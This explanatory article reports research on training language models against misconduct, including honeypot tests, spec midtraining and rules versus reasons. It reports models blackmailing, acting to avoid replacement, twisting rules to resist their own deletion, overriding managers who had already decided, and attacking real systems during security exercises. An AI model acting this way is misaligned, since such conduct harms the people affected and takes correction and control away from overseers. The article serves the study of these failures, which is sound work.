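Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the synthetic honeypot scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never resorted to blackmail in tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on those scenarios.

A honeypot is useful as a safety test only if a model's behaviour in it indicates behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs in each of 100 equally common kinds of situation, and the developer tests only one kind. Training on close copies of that test might cut misconduct there to zero without affecting the other 99 kinds. The developer's only test would then show no misconduct, although the average rate over all situations would have fallen only from 20 to 19.8 per cent.

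Kutasov and colleagues found evidence of this in an automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct. Training on the scenarios reduced misconduct on the honeypots but not in this assessment. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall result, ahead of the models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of scenarios.

The researchers still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, but they regarded blackmail as a symptom of a broader failure. They now prefer to keep some tests unlike anything in the training data, so that an improvement is more likely to reflect a general change. But a test can lose some of this value even if the developer never trains on it, because its results can guide the choice of training data. The researchers repeatedly chose the datasets that did best on the honeypots.

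### Tools that nobody needed

Another experiment changed the setting of the safety training but not the users' requests. Anthropic's existing reinforcement learning tasks covered many topics, but most were chats that contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools the model could call and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request.

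The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present, so the new tasks still differed greatly from the honeypots. Even so, misconduct on the honeypots fell faster during training when the mixture included the new tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* describes the reduction in misconduct as substantial in its introduction, but calls the improvement "small but significant" in its results section.

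This is some of the clearest evidence that the range of settings matters, because the users' requests stayed the same. A model trained only on plain chats may learn to associate caution with the chat format. Adding tool descriptions to some of those chats weakens that association, even if the model never uses a tool. But the researchers also changed the system prompts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tool descriptions.

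### The cheese experiment

Reasons can also affect what a model learns if it reads them before seeing any demonstrations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec and explain the reasons behind it. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave, such as Claude's constitution. The documents include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*. The model then learns from demonstrations in the usual way.

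A toy experiment shows why the extra stage might help. Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer affordable things, but has only conversations about cheese in which the model prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These preferences are consistent with valuing affordability, but also with valuing American culture or having opinions only about cheese.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data.

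The first model then preferred more affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The demonstrations contributed too, since models trained on the documents but not the cheese demonstrations showed the intended values less strongly.

The two models differed on politics, but a test that asked only about cheese would not have distinguished them. More cheese conversations of the same kind would not have resolved the ambiguity, because both explanations fit them equally well. The documents resolved it by supplying information that the demonstrations lacked. The Decoder reports that the documents had to explain explicitly that the behaviour followed from the value, and that it was not enough for the two to appear together.

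### From cheese to agents

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about how a model might try to preserve itself and protect its own goals. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to accept being replaced calmly.

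Each demonstration was a conversation with one user request and one response, and none involved agent tasks. In the tests, however, the model worked as a company's email agent and learned from the messages that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger, but to behave well it had to accept being replaced.

The researchers compared their method with demonstrations that included written reasoning before each response. They based this comparison on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. The table shows average misconduct for two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen.

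| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The Decoder describes the middle row of the table as the results of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, but Li and colleagues based that row only on the method's supervised fine-tuning stage. The table therefore does not show how the full method would have performed.

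The documents and demonstrations were much more effective together than alone. Demonstrations without written reasoning, when combined with the documents, did better than demonstrations with reasoning but no documents. This could be useful because developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and training that reasoning directly may make it a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

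### When there are enough demonstrations

How much the documents help depends on how much other training the model receives. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. The combined method did better at every size. It needed roughly 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach about the same level of misconduct for Qwen2.5, and 10 or 60 times fewer for Qwen3, depending on whether the demonstrations included reasoning.

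Those ratios count only demonstrations and leave out the 41 million tokens of documents. Demonstrations may be the scarcer resource, but total training data did not fall by the same proportion.

With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misconduct without the documents, and the gap between the two methods closed. The test can't separate methods that both score close to zero, so the combined method might still do better in harder situations. But a developer that already trains a model extensively on reasoning may gain little from the extra stage. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to find out.

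### More rules or more reasons

A developer that finds a gap in its rules can add rules to cover it, or explain the existing ones so the model can work out what to do. Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specs built on the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each one. The third divided the rules into many detailed sub-rules and was as long as the second. They trained the Qwen models on equal amounts of data for each spec.

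Both the sub-rules and the reasons reduced misconduct compared with the five rules alone. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In The Decoder's example, a model treats its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule is meant to prevent.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
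| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| With added sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| With added reasons | 2% | 0% |

The reasons helped more here, especially for Qwen2.5. A model that knows only the wording of a rule against irreversible actions might read it as forbidding deletion. If the model also knows that the rule protects people's ability to correct mistakes, it is harder for the model to use the rule against them. But the improvement from the sub-rules is evidence that wider coverage can also help. The Decoder also reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human, so reasons can also be too vague to guide behaviour.

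### Whether the effect lasts

The Decoder notes that Li and colleagues studied only one kind of misconduct and did not test their method under reinforcement learning, which might undo the effect of the documents. Kutasov and colleagues tested a similar approach on Claude. They trained it on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures come from the blackmail test alone, so they are not directly comparable with the 22 per cent average for Sonnet 4.

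They then prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on constitutional documents, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, high-quality examples of harmless conduct, or answers to questions about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make them less harmful, and the advantage of the documents and the high-quality examples lasted throughout.

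Further safety training did not erase the effect, but this result does not show what would happen if the reward favoured misconduct, for example in a programming task that a model could pass by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to exploit such rewards.

The documents also did not fully connect the model to the intended character. It gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that can describe Claude's values without treating them as its own may know the constitution but not always act on it. But models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less often, so the training affected their behaviour as well as their recall.

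Anthropic ran the Claude experiments, and the midtraining study came from its fellowship programme, with Kutasov as one of the advisers. The two studies therefore do not independently confirm each other. Li and colleagues have published their code and data, so others can check the Qwen results. The Claude experiments depend on Anthropic's own training systems, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may find that undocumented details matter.

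### New situations for newer models

Anthropic has used the new methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which showed no misconduct in the company's agentic misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result covers only the situations they tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports failures in new situations.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove some of a model's internal representations. Its managers overrule it, but it still has access to the training files. Five Claude models changed or blocked the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs each, and Opus 4.5 did so in 8. Each time, they told the team what they had done. So Opus 4.5 had not learned to respect its managers' decisions in all situations, although its openness made the interference much easier to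 correct than covert sabotage.

The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted this one while testing it on Opus 4.5 and other models. The Opus 4.5 rate also comes from only 20 runs, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 22 to 61 per cent.

In a security test in July 2026, a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, acted differently from what it said. It tried to insert malicious code into a real software project unrelated to its assigned exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the situation for the UK AI Security Institute, with simulated responses so that nobody could be harmed. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a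 real person outside the exercise.

With more information added, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was not permitted. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. A further section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would resemble the gap in Claude 4. They did not test this explanation, and doing so would require detailed information about the training. Direct questions can also prompt a model to consider harm that it would otherwise overlook while pursuing a goal.

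In four other incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises, and some of the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training data and found no single one, but adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced this kind of biased reasoning on a separate test. The company suggests that such additions may partly explain why its newer models do better.

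Anthropic's pre-release tests also had a gap, because none used a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added tests for this situation and expects that other gaps remain.
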